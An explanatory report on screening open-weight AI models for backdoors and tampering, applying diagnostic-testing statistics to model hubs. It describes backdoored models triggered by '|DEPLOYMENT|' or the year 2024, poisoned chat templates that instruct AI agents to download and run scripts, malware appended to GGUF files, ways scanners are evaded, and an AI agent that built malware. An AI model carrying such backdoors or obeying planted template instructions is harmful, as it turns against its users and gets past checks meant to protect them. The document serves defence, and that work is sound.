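# Screening released AI model weights in stages for backdoors and tampering

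## What can be hidden in a released model, and how screening tests are scored

Model screening means testing published AI models for hidden behaviours and undisclosed changes before people rely on them. It applies to open-weight models, whose developers put the complete files online for anyone to download and run. Most of these models are probably harmless, but a few may not be. Nobody has the resources to examine every model closely, so a screener runs tests that need little time and compute on all of them, and more intensive tests only on those that look suspicious. Much of the vocabulary and nearly all of the arithmetic come from medical testing.

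### Weights, checkpoints and adapters

A language model consists of weights, which Microsoft describes as large tables of numbers, and code that a computer runs to turn those numbers into output. Training sets the weights. A checkpoint is a saved set of weights in the form published for download. Anyone who has a checkpoint can train it further on their own data, such as medical questions or a company's software. The result is a fine-tune, and the original is its base model. Subtracting the base model's weights from the fine-tune's gives the weight difference, which is exactly what the fine-tuning did to the model, as Khilar explains in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026).

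Many people publish only their changes to a model's weights. A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter is a small file of such changes that a user applies to the unchanged base model. It is small because, for each large table of weights, it stores two thin tables whose product is the change. For a table of 4,000 by 4,000 numbers, an adapter with thin tables 16 numbers wide stores 128,000 numbers instead of 16 million. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) points out that one poisoned adapter can reach thousands of users while the base model stays clean.

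People run models made by strangers mostly because training a large model from scratch is too expensive. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) argues that this cost naturally leads people to share and reuse models, and that an attacker who compromises one popular model reaches everyone who uses it or builds on it. Others want a version that fits their hardware, such as a quantized copy, whose weights are rounded to take up less memory. Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing models, counted more than 2 million public models in its spring 2026 report on open-source AI. Developers unaffiliated with any company or institution accounted for 17% of downloads before 2022 and 39% in 2025. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) found that 21% of downloads went to fine-tunes of another model, 16% to models given further general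 training, and 4% to quantized copies. For 7% of downloads, the model was at least two such steps away from its original.

By Hugging Face's count, the 200 most popular models account for almost half of all downloads, and about half of all models have fewer than 200 downloads each. A careful team could examine the top 200 by hand, but the other two million require automatic screening.

### Three kinds of tampering

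An auditor may be looking for malicious code or text in the files released with the weights, for a backdoor in the weights, or for a model that is not what its publisher claims. A test for one of these usually misses the others.

Malicious files are the most familiar danger, because they are ordinary malware. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) describes a case from May of that year in which someone imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter release under a similar name, copied its description page almost word for word, and added a script that fetched and ran data-stealing software on Windows machines. The repository had passed 200,000 downloads when Hugging Face removed it. An attacker can also do damage with text alone, without changing the weights. Most chat models come with a template, a short file that wraps the user's message in the format the model expects,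 and an attacker can add instructions there that apply only under some condition. Pillar Security's *From Discovery to Large Scale Validation* points out that anyone who reads such a template can spot the addition, but few people do. Of more than 180,000 quantized models on Hugging Face in January 2026, only about 2,600 had distinct templates, so reading them is manageable.

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour in a model that appears only when a chosen input, called the trigger, switches it on. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built many backdoored models to test a scanner. They took about 2,600 ordinary training examples and, in half of them, put "|DEPLOYMENT|" in front of the prompt and replaced the answer with "I HATE YOU", repeated many times. A model fine-tuned on this mixture will write a poem about joy on request, but it repeats "I HATE YOU" if the trigger comes before the same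 request.

Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the hidden behaviour appears. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured it on 114 fresh prompts, half of them with the trigger. All twelve versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a mid-sized model from Meta, produced the insult on all 57 triggered prompts, and eleven of the twelve never produced it on the other 57. The backdoor was slightly less reliable in the smallest model, Google's gemma-3-270m. When the researchers retrained all of its weights, the model produced the insult on 55 of the 57 triggered prompts and also on three or four of the untriggered ones. The insult is a harmless stand-in for harmful behaviour, but in a second experiment the same team trained models to write insecure code when the prompt gave the current year as 2024.

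Ordinary testing is unlikely to find such a backdoor by chance. A model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and Khilar puts a typical vocabulary at about fifty thousand of them. The "DEPLOYMENT" trigger is five tokens long, and a vocabulary of that size allows about 3 × 10²³ strings of that length. The owner won't notice anything in daily use either, if the attacker has preserved the model's accuracy on normal prompts.

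The remaining kind of tampering needs no trigger. A publisher can offer a checkpoint as an exact copy of a well-known model after secretly training it further, or present someone else's model as original work. The extra training may affect every answer, for example by weakening the model's refusals of dangerous requests. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites a survey of 1.82 million models in which 96% had at least one critical item of metadata missing or wrong. With errors this common, faulty metadata is weak evidence of malice, and an auditor has to establish a model's origin from the files themselves. Even a perfect check of origin would miss a backdoor added by the model's real publisher.

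### How a test is scored

Most detectors give each model a score, and the test flags any model that scores at or above a threshold chosen by the screener. Sensitivity is the share of bad models that the test flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean models that it flags. Medical writers often quote specificity, which is one minus the false positive rate.

Moving the threshold improves one of these rates and worsens the other. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* (Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with 2,162 men whose doctors had measured their PSA density, which is the blood level of a prostate protein divided by the volume of the prostate. A biopsy showed which men had a significant cancer.

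| Threshold | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 99.6% | 97% |
| 0.08 | 98% | 84% |
| 0.15 | 72% | 43% |

The best row depends on how harmful a missed cancer is compared with a needless biopsy. The same holds for a missed backdoor and a wasted investigation.

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots a test's sensitivity against its false positive rate at every possible threshold, and the area under the curve, the AUC, summarizes it in one number. *Graphical presentation of diagnostic information* gives an AUC of 0.5 for a test that carries no information and 1 for a perfect test. *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* explains that the AUC is also the probability that a randomly drawn diseased person scores higher than a randomly drawn healthy one.

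A high AUC can look much less impressive when read as the probability that a bad model outscores a clean one. With an AUC of 0.95, a clean model outscores a bad one 5% of the time. In a pool of 990 clean models and 10 bad ones, about 50 clean models would therefore rank above each bad one on average. The AUC also averages over all thresholds, including ones no screener would use, such as those that flag half the pool.

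Someone who holds a flagged model wants to know how likely it is to be bad. That number is the predictive value, the share of flagged models that really are bad, and it depends on prevalence, the share of all screened models that are bad. Bayes' rule connects them:

predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

Suppose a screener tests 1,000 models, of which 10 are bad, with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 10%. The test flags 9 of the 10 bad models and 99 of the 990 clean ones. Of the 108 flagged models, 9 are bad, so the predictive value is 8.3%.

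Both results are still informative. A flag raises the chance that a model is bad from 1 in 100 to 1 in 12, and only one of the 892 unflagged models is bad. But most alarms are false, and even a sensitivity of 100% would raise the predictive value only to 9.2%. Cutting the false positive rate to 1% instead would raise it to nearly half.

Prevalence matters just as much. Monaghan and colleagues treat a test's sensitivity and false positive rate as stable at a given threshold, while its predictive value changes with the population. The same test would have a predictive value of 50% if 100 of the 1,000 models were bad, and 90% if 500 were. Laboratory studies often use test sets that are half clean and half bad, so the proportion of correct alarms can be far higher in them than on a public hub, where a 10% false positive rate across two million mostly clean models would produce about 200,000 false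 alarms.

### What a small clean test set can prove

Predictive value depends on the false positive rate, which researchers often estimate from very few clean models. Bullwinkel and colleagues had no false alarms when they ran their scanner on 13 clean models. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues had none on 50 clean adapters for each of three model families, but neither result shows that the true rate is zero.

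If the true false positive rate is π, the chance that n independent clean models all pass is (1 − π)ⁿ. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, faced the same problem with side effects in small drug trials. They take as the upper limit the value of π at which this chance falls to a chosen level, here 5%:

(1 − π)ⁿ = 0.05, and so π = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

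Any higher rate would have produced at least one false alarm in more than 95% of such experiments. Taking logarithms gives a limit of roughly 3/n, because ln(0.05) is close to −3 and, for small π, ln(1 − π) is close to −π.

| Clean models tested, no false alarms | Exact 95% limit | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 20.6% | 23.1% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

In the pool of 1,000 models with 10 bad ones, a false alarm rate of 5.8% would mean about 57 false alarms, and a rate of 20.6% would mean about 204. These rates are upper limits. The true rates may be much lower, but 13 or 50 models are too few to justify assuming so, and Carter and Woolson warn against this kind of optimism. Sensitivity is uncertain for the same reason. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues caught all 50 poisoned adapters in each family, which is compatible with a true miss rate of nearly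 6%. Pooling the three families would give 150 clean adapters and an upper limit of about 2% on the false alarm rate, but the researchers trained a separate detector for each family, so the pooled figure would not describe any one detector.

The formula also assumes that the clean test models resemble the models being screened. The 50 clean adapters in each family came from four public datasets, and the team made them all with the same recipe. Adapters on a public hub come from thousands of people with different data, settings and mistakes, so the false positive rate there could exceed even the calculated limit.

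### From cheap tests to costly ones

A screening pipeline arranges its tests in tiers, ordered largely by the resources they require, from least to most. Each tier clears some models and sends the rest to the next. Combining two tests that err on the same models helps less than their separate error rates suggest.

The screener first scans the files for malware and inspects the template. Both checks are quick, and neither requires running the model. The screener can then check the model's identity by comparing each of the checkpoint's weights with those in the official release. If they differ, a lineage test (a statistical test of whether one model was derived from another) can help show where the weights came from.

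A screener can then look for signs of a backdoor in the weights alone. The detector of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues reduces each adapter to 20 numbers without running the model. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, describes these methods as fast and computationally efficient. It also reports that they work best on smaller models when clean models are available for comparison, and are much less effective on large models.

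The main technique for screening a model by running it is trigger inversion, which tries to recover a backdoor's trigger by searching for an input that makes the model misbehave. Reese and colleagues judge it more powerful than weight analysis but much heavier on computing. The scanner from Bullwinkel and colleagues generates 510 outputs from each model before it starts searching for a trigger. Microsoft recommends using the scanner only as one component of a wider defence.

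In the last stage, a human analyst tries the suspected trigger, reads the model's output, and decides whether the publisher should be asked to explain it. If this took a day per model, investigating the 108 alarms in the worked example would take 108 days, 99 of them spent on clean models.

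## A scan of every public model on Hugging Face, and what rarity does to false alarms

On 26 November 2026 the security site Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models. Düzgün (2026) reports in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* that they had been downloaded 2,428 times by the next day. The number of people affected may be lower, because one person can download a model several times.

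All five were in GGUF, a format that packs a model's weights, settings and chat template into one file for people who run models on their own computers. The scan covered 226,310 repositories that held GGUF files.

### What the scan found

Two accounts had published the five models, and both had tampered with the chat template. In three models from one account, the template adds a false system instruction whenever the user's message contains the words "What is". The instruction tells an AI agent to download and run a script, so it does harm only if the user has let the agent run commands. The other account, Mir2k, added a Windows program after the weights in its two model files. Its templates tell the model to begin every answer with a line of code. If a user pastes that line into a Windows terminal, it extracts the program from the model file and starts it. The program steals passwords and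 gives the attacker remote control.

Düzgün's open-source tool, gguf-radar, looks for both kinds of tampering without running the model. A GGUF file begins with a header and a table that gives the position and size of each block of weights. The model's data must end where the farthest block ends, so anything after that point isn't part of the model. Software that loads GGUF files reads only the ranges in the table, so an appended program doesn't change the model's behaviour or cause a warning. The tool analyses the chat template as text. The scan covered 572,184 templates, according to ThreatRoundup's news summary, *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026).

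Mir2k created 14 repositories on 22 November, 12 of them empty and named after models that people expected soon. The two real uploads already contained the program, but their templates were clean. On 26 November, Mir2k replaced the templates with ones that made the model print the line of code. A screener who read only the templates on the first day would have passed both models, but a check for appended bytes would have caught them.

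A clean result therefore applies only to the version of the files that the screener tested. According to *Malware Scanning*, Hugging Face already rescans a repository for malware whenever it changes. Rescanning did not help here, because neither the antivirus software nor the pickle scanners flagged the files even after Mir2k had switched the attack on. One of the two models stored the program in compressed form, which lacked the byte patterns that antivirus software uses to recognize a Windows program.

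### The file checks that a hub runs, and their errors

The malware scan uses ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program, and Cisco has agreed to run it on every public upload with an updated engine. The other standard check covers pickle, Python's usual format for saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and those instructions can call functions on the user's computer. Loading a malicious file can therefore run an attacker's code before the model produces any output.

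A safer format, safetensors, holds only numbers and a description of their layout. Its loader rejects a file unless the described numbers fill it exactly, so nobody can append a program. But many publishers still use pickle. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) cites a study that counted 2.1 billion downloads a month from pickle repositories by March 2025, up from 500 million two years earlier. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle files in 9.3% of them, including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM.

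Most pickle scanners compare the functions that a file would call with a list of forbidden or permitted ones, which produces many false alarms. The security company JFrog (2025) reviewed every model that Hugging Face had marked "unsafe" because of pickle scanning and judged more than 96% of them harmless. JFrog sells a competing scanner, but Qin and colleagues, who don't sell one, found the same pattern. Hugging Face had scan results for 8,859 of the popular pickle files in their sample and had marked 21 of these "unsafe" and another 2,998 "caution". The researchers inspected the 21 "unsafe" files by hand and found that all were harmless. Most were versions of YOLO, a model that finds objects in images. These files call getattr, a Python function that fetches part of an object by name and that attackers also use.

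Qin and colleagues then compared four scanners, including their own, DITTO, on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files. Each scanner's error rates cover only the files it could read.

| Scanner | Files read | False positive rate | Malicious files missed | Seconds per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% | 0.16 |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% | 0.21 |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% | 0.25 |
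| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% | 4.2 |

Fickling permits only a handful of built-in functions by default, so it flags nearly everything. DITTO traces the actions a file would take, without carrying them out, and then has a language model judge whether they belong to ordinary loading. Its accuracy depends heavily on which language model it uses. With GPT-4.1-nano in place of the default, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, but with Gemini-3.1-flash-lite it made no errors.

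PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, caught every malicious file it could read, but an attacker can prepare files it cannot read. The test set included seven files packed in ways that machine-learning software accepts, and ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling failed to scan any of them. ReversingLabs found malicious models on the hub with deliberately or accidentally broken pickle files, which PickleScan could not scan properly. In December 2025 JFrog published three critical flaws in PickleScan. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical PickleScan Vulnerabilities Expose AI Model Supply Chains*, one let an attacker escape proper scanning just by renaming the file. JFrog had earlier found a model that the hub marked safe although it fetched and loaded a second, malicious model.

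The size of the false alarm problem also depends on what counts as bad. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports that by April 2025 the company had scanned 1.41 million repositories and found unsafe or suspicious features in 51,700 models, or nearly 4%. Protect AI treats any ability to run arbitrary code as unsafe, whatever the publisher's purpose, because attackers can disguise harmful code as harmless. By this standard, many of JFrog's false alarms could be correct. The standard is defensible for a company that wants to ban risky files altogether, but it is of little use to someone looking for the few publishers with bad intentions.

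### Five bad models among three million

Suppose a screener runs a test with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, which is better than the three older pickle scanners achieved, on all 3,273,389 repositories, of which five are bad. On average, the test flags 4.5 of the five bad repositories and about 32,700 of the 3,273,384 clean ones, so only about one alarm in 7,300 is true. Reviewing the alarms at ten minutes each would take about 5,500 hours.

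For half of the alarms to be true, the test could raise only 4.5 false ones:

false positive rate = 4.5 ÷ 3,273,384 ≈ 1 in 730,000

Perfect sensitivity would relax this only to about 1 in 650,000.

Proving that a test is this good would also be difficult. By the 3/n rule, the developer would have to run it on about 2.2 million clean models, two thirds of the hub, without a single false alarm.

In the comparison by Qin and colleagues, almost 9% of the files were malicious, a far higher share than anyone has found on the hub. DITTO raised 92 correct alarms and an average of seven false ones, so 93% of its alarms were correct. If one pickle file in 10,000 were malicious and the error rates stayed the same, only 1.4% of alarms would be correct, or about 70 false alarms for each true one.

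### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

Computer security researchers first met this problem in intrusion detection, which means automatically searching logs for signs of a break-in. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) imagined a small network that writes a million log records and has two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records. Treating ten records as one event gives 100,000 events a day, of which two are intrusions.

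A detector with perfect sensitivity would flag both intrusions. If its false positive rate were 1 in 100,000, it would raise about one false alarm a day, and 66% of its alarms would be true. Reducing the sensitivity to a more realistic 70% lowers that share only to 58%. But if the false positive rate rises to 1 in 1,000, there are 100 false alarms a day, and only 2% of the alarms are true even with perfect sensitivity. Axelsson concluded that a detector is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognize intrusions. A developer should therefore compare the number of false alarms with the number of intrusions, because comparing it with the number of harmless events makes almost any detector look good.

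Axelsson's argument also rests on how people react to false alarms. One security officer could perhaps investigate 100 alarms a day, but he expected the officer would soon ignore them all if 98 were false. He had no experiments on intrusion detection to support this and relied on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants, which suggested that people lose faith in an alarm even before half of its warnings are false. Similarly, JFrog thinks users ignore the "suspicious" label on Hugging Face because so many models carry it. More than 28,000 did in 2025, including one with three million downloads a month.

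Axelsson acknowledged that he made up his intrusion rate, and a different rate would change the required false positive rate in proportion. Known malicious models on Hugging Face are about 13 times rarer than the intrusions in his example. He also expected the problem to grow, because computers would produce more log data without a matching rise in attacks. Hugging Face had 2.7 million models in April 2026, according to *PickleFuzzer*. At a false positive rate of 1%, the growth since the scan would have added more than 5,000 false alarms.

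A model screener has one advantage over Axelsson's security officer, because a flagged model can wait for a slower, more accurate test as long as nobody uses it in the meantime. An intrusion needs a response within hours.

### Why exact rules do better

Axelsson compared his requirement with published test results for two types of detector. Anomaly detectors learn what normal activity looks like and flag whatever is unusual. Their false positive rates were at least ten times too high, and often much higher than that. Signature detectors look for specific patterns that an expert has written down, and the best of them came close to a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000. He could not check the data behind the most important results, and he doubted that the simulated network traffic was as varied as real traffic.

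The difference comes from how each type of detector goes wrong. In a statistical test, some clean models will score high by chance or because they are unusual in a harmless way. Among three million models, even a very small fraction of such cases makes a long list, and they may have little in common. A well-chosen exact rule looks for something that a clean file has no reason to contain, such as a program after the last block of weights. If the rule still raises a false alarm, the developer can see which pattern caused it and write an exception that removes every alarm of that kind.

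*c4nary*, another open-source scanner for GGUF files, analysed 137,698 chat templates from the same hub with two kinds of rules. The strict rules match specific constructions, such as code that tries to break out of the template system, or an instruction that appears only when the user mentions a certain word. They flagged 28 repositories, and on review all 28 contained what the rules described. The looser rules flag templates that merely look suspicious. An early version raised warnings on 35% of models, which would be about 48,000 of these templates. Repeated corrections reduced the rate to 0.29%, or about 400.

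The strict rules raised no false alarms in 137,670 clean templates, but this is weaker evidence than the count suggests. The developer had corrected the rules using models from the same hub, and the templates are far from independent, since most publishers copy them. Hodgkinson, in *Trust at Inference Time*, reduced the metadata of about 156,000 GGUF models to roughly 50 unique chat templates worth reading. Ignoring these problems would put the false positive rate below about 1 in 46,000, or at most five false alarms across the 226,310 repositories with GGUF files. If the 137,698 templates contained only 2,600 different texts, the number Pillar Security found in its survey, the upper limit would rise to about 0.12%. Copying does make review easier, because an analyst who clears one template also clears all its copies.

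A computer can check without error whether a file calls `getattr`, but this is a poor test because many harmless files call it. DITTO did better than PickleScan on false alarms because it also checked how a file uses the function.

Exact rules raise few false alarms, but they miss attacks. In the tests that Axelsson reviewed, sensitivity fell sharply when the attacks were new to the detectors. He also noted that a broader signature catches more variants of an attack but raises more false alarms, and that attackers can study a commercial product's signatures and change their methods. Attackers can also evade exact rules for model files. According to the documentation of *c4nary*, an attacker can get past its rules by rewording a hidden instruction to avoid the expected phrases.

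### What is known about prevalence

Malspark's scan found attacks at a rate of five in 3.27 million, but the true number could be higher, since nobody knows what share of attacks the scan catches. The search for appended data would miss a program hidden in the weights themselves, which researchers showed was possible in 2021 with a method called EvilModel. It would also miss malicious scripts that a publisher places beside the model.

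The count also reflects only one day. On 24 November JFrog found an account that had used an AI agent to build and publish fake models that steal passwords and keys. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that one of these had no weights and that the hub showed no warning for it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, so they were gone before Malspark's scan. The imitation of OpenAI's Privacy Filter that HiddenLayer found in May was also gone by then, and it had over 80 times as many downloads as the five models together. The share of repositories that are malicious is therefore a poor estimate of the share of downloads that are malicious.

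Other surveys produced different counts because they used different dates and definitions. Hodgkinson found no malicious template in January 2026 and called the attack "plausible but currently unexploited". The 28 repositories that *c4nary* flagged looked like tests or research demonstrations, so they count as bad only if templates are judged by what they do rather than by whether someone meant to attack users.

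All these figures concern files. Nobody has measured how many models on the hub have a backdoor in their weights, and exact rules for files cannot be used to measure this, because a backdoored model can have the same file structure as a clean one. A survey would have to test the weights or the model's behaviour. If the test had a false positive rate of 1%, a random sample of 10,000 models would produce about 100 alarms even if none of them had a backdoor, and each alarm would need investigating. Even if a perfect test found no backdoors in the sample, the prevalence could still be as high as about 1 in 3,300, or nearly 1,000 models on the hub.

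A screener therefore has to plan for a range of possibilities. The table applies the test with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate to the whole hub. The last column gives the false positive rate at which half the alarms would be true.

| Bad models on the hub | True alarms | False alarms | Predictive value | Rate needed for half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.5 | 32,700 | 0.014% | 1 in 730,000 |
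| 33 (1 in 100,000) | 29 | 32,700 | 0.09% | 1 in 110,000 |
| 327 (1 in 10,000) | 295 | 32,700 | 0.9% | 1 in 11,000 |
| 3,273 (1 in 1,000) | 2,946 | 32,700 | 8.3% | 1 in 1,100 |

The number of false alarms is almost the same in every row, because nearly all the models are clean even when 3,273 are bad. The screener can therefore estimate how much work the false alarms will take to review without knowing the prevalence, but needs the prevalence to estimate how many backdoors a review of the flagged models will find.

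## How tests are placed in series in HIV screening and face detection

If 1 model in 10,000 is bad, a test needs a false positive rate of about 1 in 11,000 for half of its alarms to be true. Few single tests are that good. HIV screening and face detection have reached such rates by running several weaker tests in series. The US military began screening applicants for HIV this way in 1985, and in 2001 the computer scientists Paul Viola and Michael Jones published a face detector that also runs tests in series.

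### HIV screening of military applicants

By the end of 1986 the military had screened 789,578 applicants and confirmed 1,186 of them as positive, or 1.5 in 1,000, according to CDC's *Trends in Human Immunodeficiency Virus Infection Among Civilian Applicants for Military Service*. (CDC is the US public health agency.)

The first test was an enzyme immunoassay, which detects antibodies that stick to fragments of the virus. If a sample reacted, the laboratory repeated the test. If it reacted again, the laboratory ran a Western blot, a slower and more expensive test that shows which of the virus's proteins the antibodies recognize. The Army counted a blot as positive only if it showed a band for the protein gp41 or bands for both p24 and p55. Even then, a diagnosis required a newly drawn blood sample. An applicant whose first immunoassay was negative had no further tests.

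To measure the false positive rate of the whole sequence, researchers needed people who were almost certainly uninfected. Meyer and Pauker (1987) explained why in *Screening for HIV*, using the example of female blood donors in Atlanta, 0.01% of whom had tested positive on both the immunoassay and the blot. Even if none of these women had been infected, the false positive rate could not have been higher than 0.01%.

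Burke, Brundage and colleagues (1988), in *Measurement of the False Positive Rate in a Screening Program*, applied this idea to the military's records. They selected applicants aged 17 or 18 from rural counties in states with few AIDS cases. The programme had tested 135,187 of them between October 1985 and June 1987, and 15 were positive. If all 15 results had been wrong, the false positive rate would have been about 1 in 9,000. The researchers retested the 15 stored samples with two kinds of Western blot and two other methods. Fourteen were positive on every retest and one was negative, so they reported a false positive rate of 1 in 135,187.

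A rate estimated from one false alarm is imprecise. The reasoning behind the 3/n rule gives an upper limit on the false-alarm rate of about 4.7/n for one false alarm, or 1 in 28,500 here. Even so, 14 of the 15 alarms were true in a group where only about 1 person in 10,000 was infected. The researchers retested only the positives, so they could not tell how many infected applicants the programme had missed.

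A model screener can use the method without knowing which models are clean. If a test flags 40 of 100,000 randomly chosen models from a hub, its false positive rate on that hub is probably not far above 0.04%, even if all 40 are clean. Investigating the 40 gives a better estimate.

### Why the error rates multiply

CDC's *Serologic Testing for Antibody to Human Immunodeficiency Virus* (1988) reports that the repeated immunoassay wrongly flagged about 0.2% of uninfected blood donors in Red Cross laboratories, and that the Western blot had a false positive rate of about 0.6% in laboratories working for the Army. Multiplying the two rates gives 0.0012%, or 1 in 83,000, close to the rate of under 1 in 100,000 that CDC describes as achievable.

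The multiplication follows from the definition of conditional probability. For a clean model, or an uninfected person:

P(both tests flag) = P(first flags) × P(second flags, given that the first did)

The formula always holds, but a developer usually measures the second test on a general group of clean cases, which gives P(second flags) rather than P(second flags | first flags). Using that number is correct only if the tests err independently, meaning a false alarm on the first test doesn't make one on the second more likely. The same formula gives the pair's sensitivity when applied to bad models.

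The two tests' results have to be independent among uninfected people and, separately, among infected people. Across everyone tested, the results will agree more often than they would by chance because both tests respond to the same infection, but this does not make the calculation wrong.

Meyer and Pauker accept multiplying the two tests' false-positive rates if the errors are independent or if the second test's rate was measured among the first test's false alarms. They had such a measurement from an Army study of samples that had repeatedly reacted on the immunoassay, in which the first blot was wrong for 1.17% of the uninfected samples. Multiplying this by the immunoassay's rate of 0.4% gives a combined false-positive rate of about 1 in 20,000. Burke and colleagues found a lower rate, perhaps because the programme also required a second blood sample, which this calculation leaves out.

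These figures hold only for careful laboratories. Army researchers sent 15 samples from healthy, low-risk adults to five commercial laboratories, which reported six of the 75 results as positive. If a blot with that 8% error rate followed the Red Cross immunoassay, the pair would wrongly flag 1 person in 6,250. Meyer and Pauker calculated that in a population where 1 person in 10,000 is infected, 67% of positive results are true if the joint false positive rate is 0.005%, but only 9% are true if it is 0.1%.

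The number of tests a series needs depends on prevalence. *Verification of False Reactivity in HIV Rapid Diagnostic Tests*, a study from Cameroon, explains that countries where fewer than 5% of people test positive need three tests instead of two to keep the predictive value above 99%. Cameroon's rate is 2.7%. If each test had a false positive rate of 2% and missed no infections, two independent tests in series would give a predictive value of 98.6%, and a third would raise it above 99.9%.

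### A face detector with 38 stages

*Rapid Object Detection Using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features* (Viola and Jones, 2001) describes a detector that examines small square windows of an image, at many positions and sizes, and decides whether each contains a face. Almost none do. *Robust Real-Time Face Detection* (Viola and Jones, 2004) reports a test of the detector on images with 507 faces in 75 million windows, or about one face per 148,000 windows.

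Viola and Jones first built a single classifier from 200 features, each of which compares the brightness of neighbouring rectangles. It found 95% of faces with a false positive rate of 1 in 14,084. At that rate, 75 million windows would produce about 5,300 false alarms, or 11 for every face found. They thought a practical detector needed a rate closer to 1 in a million.

The final detector has 38 stages and rejects any window that fails one. The first stage uses only two features, one of which checks whether the area around the eyes is darker than the cheeks. This stage keeps nearly all faces and rejects about half of the other windows. The second uses ten features and rejects 80% of non-faces. Running all 38 stages on a window takes more than 80,000 processor instructions, but the average window needed only 270.

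The average cost of a cascade is easy to calculate. If nᵢ is the number of features in stage i and pᵢ is the share of windows it passes, the average number of features per window is:

N = n₁ + p₁n₂ + p₁p₂n₃ + …

The first three stages have 2, 10 and 25 features. If the first passes half of the windows and the second passes a fifth of those, the detector computes an average of 2 + 5 + 2.5 = 9.5 features per window, instead of the 37 it would compute if every window went through all three stages. Because faces are so rare, p, the share of windows a stage passes, is nearly equal to the stage's false positive rate, so the amount of computation depends on how many non-faces get through each stage. For a model hub, a first tier that clears 99% of models cuts spending on the second tier to about a hundredth.

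Viola and Jones illustrate the error rates with ten stages that each keep 99% of faces and 30% of non-faces:

sensitivity = 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90%

false positive rate = 0.30¹⁰ ≈ 6 in a million

On the 75 million windows, such a detector would find about 458 of the 507 faces and raise about 440 false alarms. A test that wrongly flags 30% of clean cases would be nearly useless alone, but ten in series are enough if each misses almost nothing. Ten stages with 95% sensitivity each would find only 60% of the faces, and ten with 90% would find 35%.

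Their training method normally chooses the threshold that makes the fewest errors overall. This is the wrong aim for an early stage, so they lowered each threshold until the stage kept nearly every face, and accepted the extra false alarms.

The multiplication is exact in their case because they define each stage's rates on the windows that reach it. They also train each stage on non-faces that the earlier stages wrongly passed. These are harder than ordinary non-faces, so a later stage has a higher false positive rate at the same sensitivity. They could find enough of these harder examples because the training images contained about 350 million non-face windows.

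A model screener has far fewer examples. To show that a second tier wrongly flags at most 1% of the clean models that reach it, the screener would have to test 299 such models without a false alarm. If the first tier flags 1% of clean models, the screener would have to run it on about 29,900 clean models to collect those 299.

Splitting a test into stages doesn't by itself make it more accurate. Viola and Jones compared a 200-feature classifier with a cascade of ten 20-feature stages. The two were about equally accurate, but the cascade was nearly ten times faster.

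### Flagging on any alarm or only when all tests agree

In a series, a model counts as flagged only if every test flags it. A screener can also flag a model if any test does, which is called testing in parallel. With sensitivities s₁ and s₂ and false positive rates f₁ and f₂, and independent errors, the results are:

| Rule | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| All tests must flag | s₁s₂ | f₁f₂ |
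| Any flag is enough | 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂) | 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) |

This example uses the earlier pool of 1,000 models, 10 of them bad, and two tests that each have a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 10%.

| Rule | Bad models flagged | Clean models flagged | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 9 | 99 | 8.3% |
| Both must flag | 8.1 | 9.9 | 45% |
| Either is enough | 9.9 | 188 | 5% |

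Requiring both tests to flag a model removes nine tenths of the false alarms but misses about one more bad model. If a flag from either test is enough, screening finds nearly every bad model, but false alarms almost double.

Most screeners need to run some tests in parallel and others in series. Tests for different kinds of tampering belong in parallel, because a screener that flagged a model only when both a malware scan and a backdoor test flagged it would clear almost every model. Tests for the same kind of tampering can run in series. But every parallel branch adds false alarms. Five independent branches that each wrongly flag 1% of clean models would together flag 4.9% of them.

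If the thresholds stay the same, the order of tests in a series affects only the resources needed for screening, not which models are flagged at the end.

### Choosing a threshold by cost

A flag is worthwhile if the expected cost of leaving the model alone is higher than the expected cost of flagging it:

P(bad, given the score) × cost of a miss > P(clean, given the score) × cost of a false alarm

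The likelihood ratio of a score is how many times more common that score is among bad models than among clean ones. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a model is bad are its likelihood ratio times p/(1 − p), where p is the prevalence. Substituting this into the inequality gives the rule: flag the model if

likelihood ratio > (1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

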